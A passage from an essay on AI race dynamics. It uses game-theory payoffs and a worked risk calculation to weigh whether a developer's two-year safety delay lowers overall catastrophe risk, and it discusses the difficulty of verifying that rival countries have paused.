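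A delay at one company achieves little if others carry on. Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for countries racing each other on AI as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

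They reject this picture because racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner. Suppose this risk lowers every payoff from racing by 1.5. A country that races alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. Each country then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Verdon's prediction that both countries would cheat could therefore come true just because both believed it.

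The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, both sides would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The newspaper argues that Amodei is preparing for the second outcome, since he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Sharing evidence of accidents with China might therefore do more good than restricting chips, but Amodei writes only one sentence about sharing evidence and three paragraphs about chips.

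Whether a delay reduces the overall risk depends on how much safer it makes a developer's AI and how much it helps rivals finish first. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 30 percent chance, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 21 percent. If the careful developer spends two years reducing its own risk to 16 percent, and the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 18.8 percent. The delay is then worthwhile even for people alive now. But if the rival's chance rises to 40 percent, the overall risk increases to 21.6 percent.

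In this example, people alive now should accept the delay if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 28 percent. If future people also count, the limit rises to about 36 percent, because almost any fall in the overall risk justifies a two-year delay.

Agreements could keep the rival's chance low, but someone has to check that both sides comply. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground ones, which other countries couldn't reliably detect. Later arms agreements limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference at companies that let them in, but Harris says nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

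Developing that technology wouldn't require anyone to slow down first. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a July letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported as an argument for building the option to pace. That option doesn't delay any cures or prevent any births until someone uses it.
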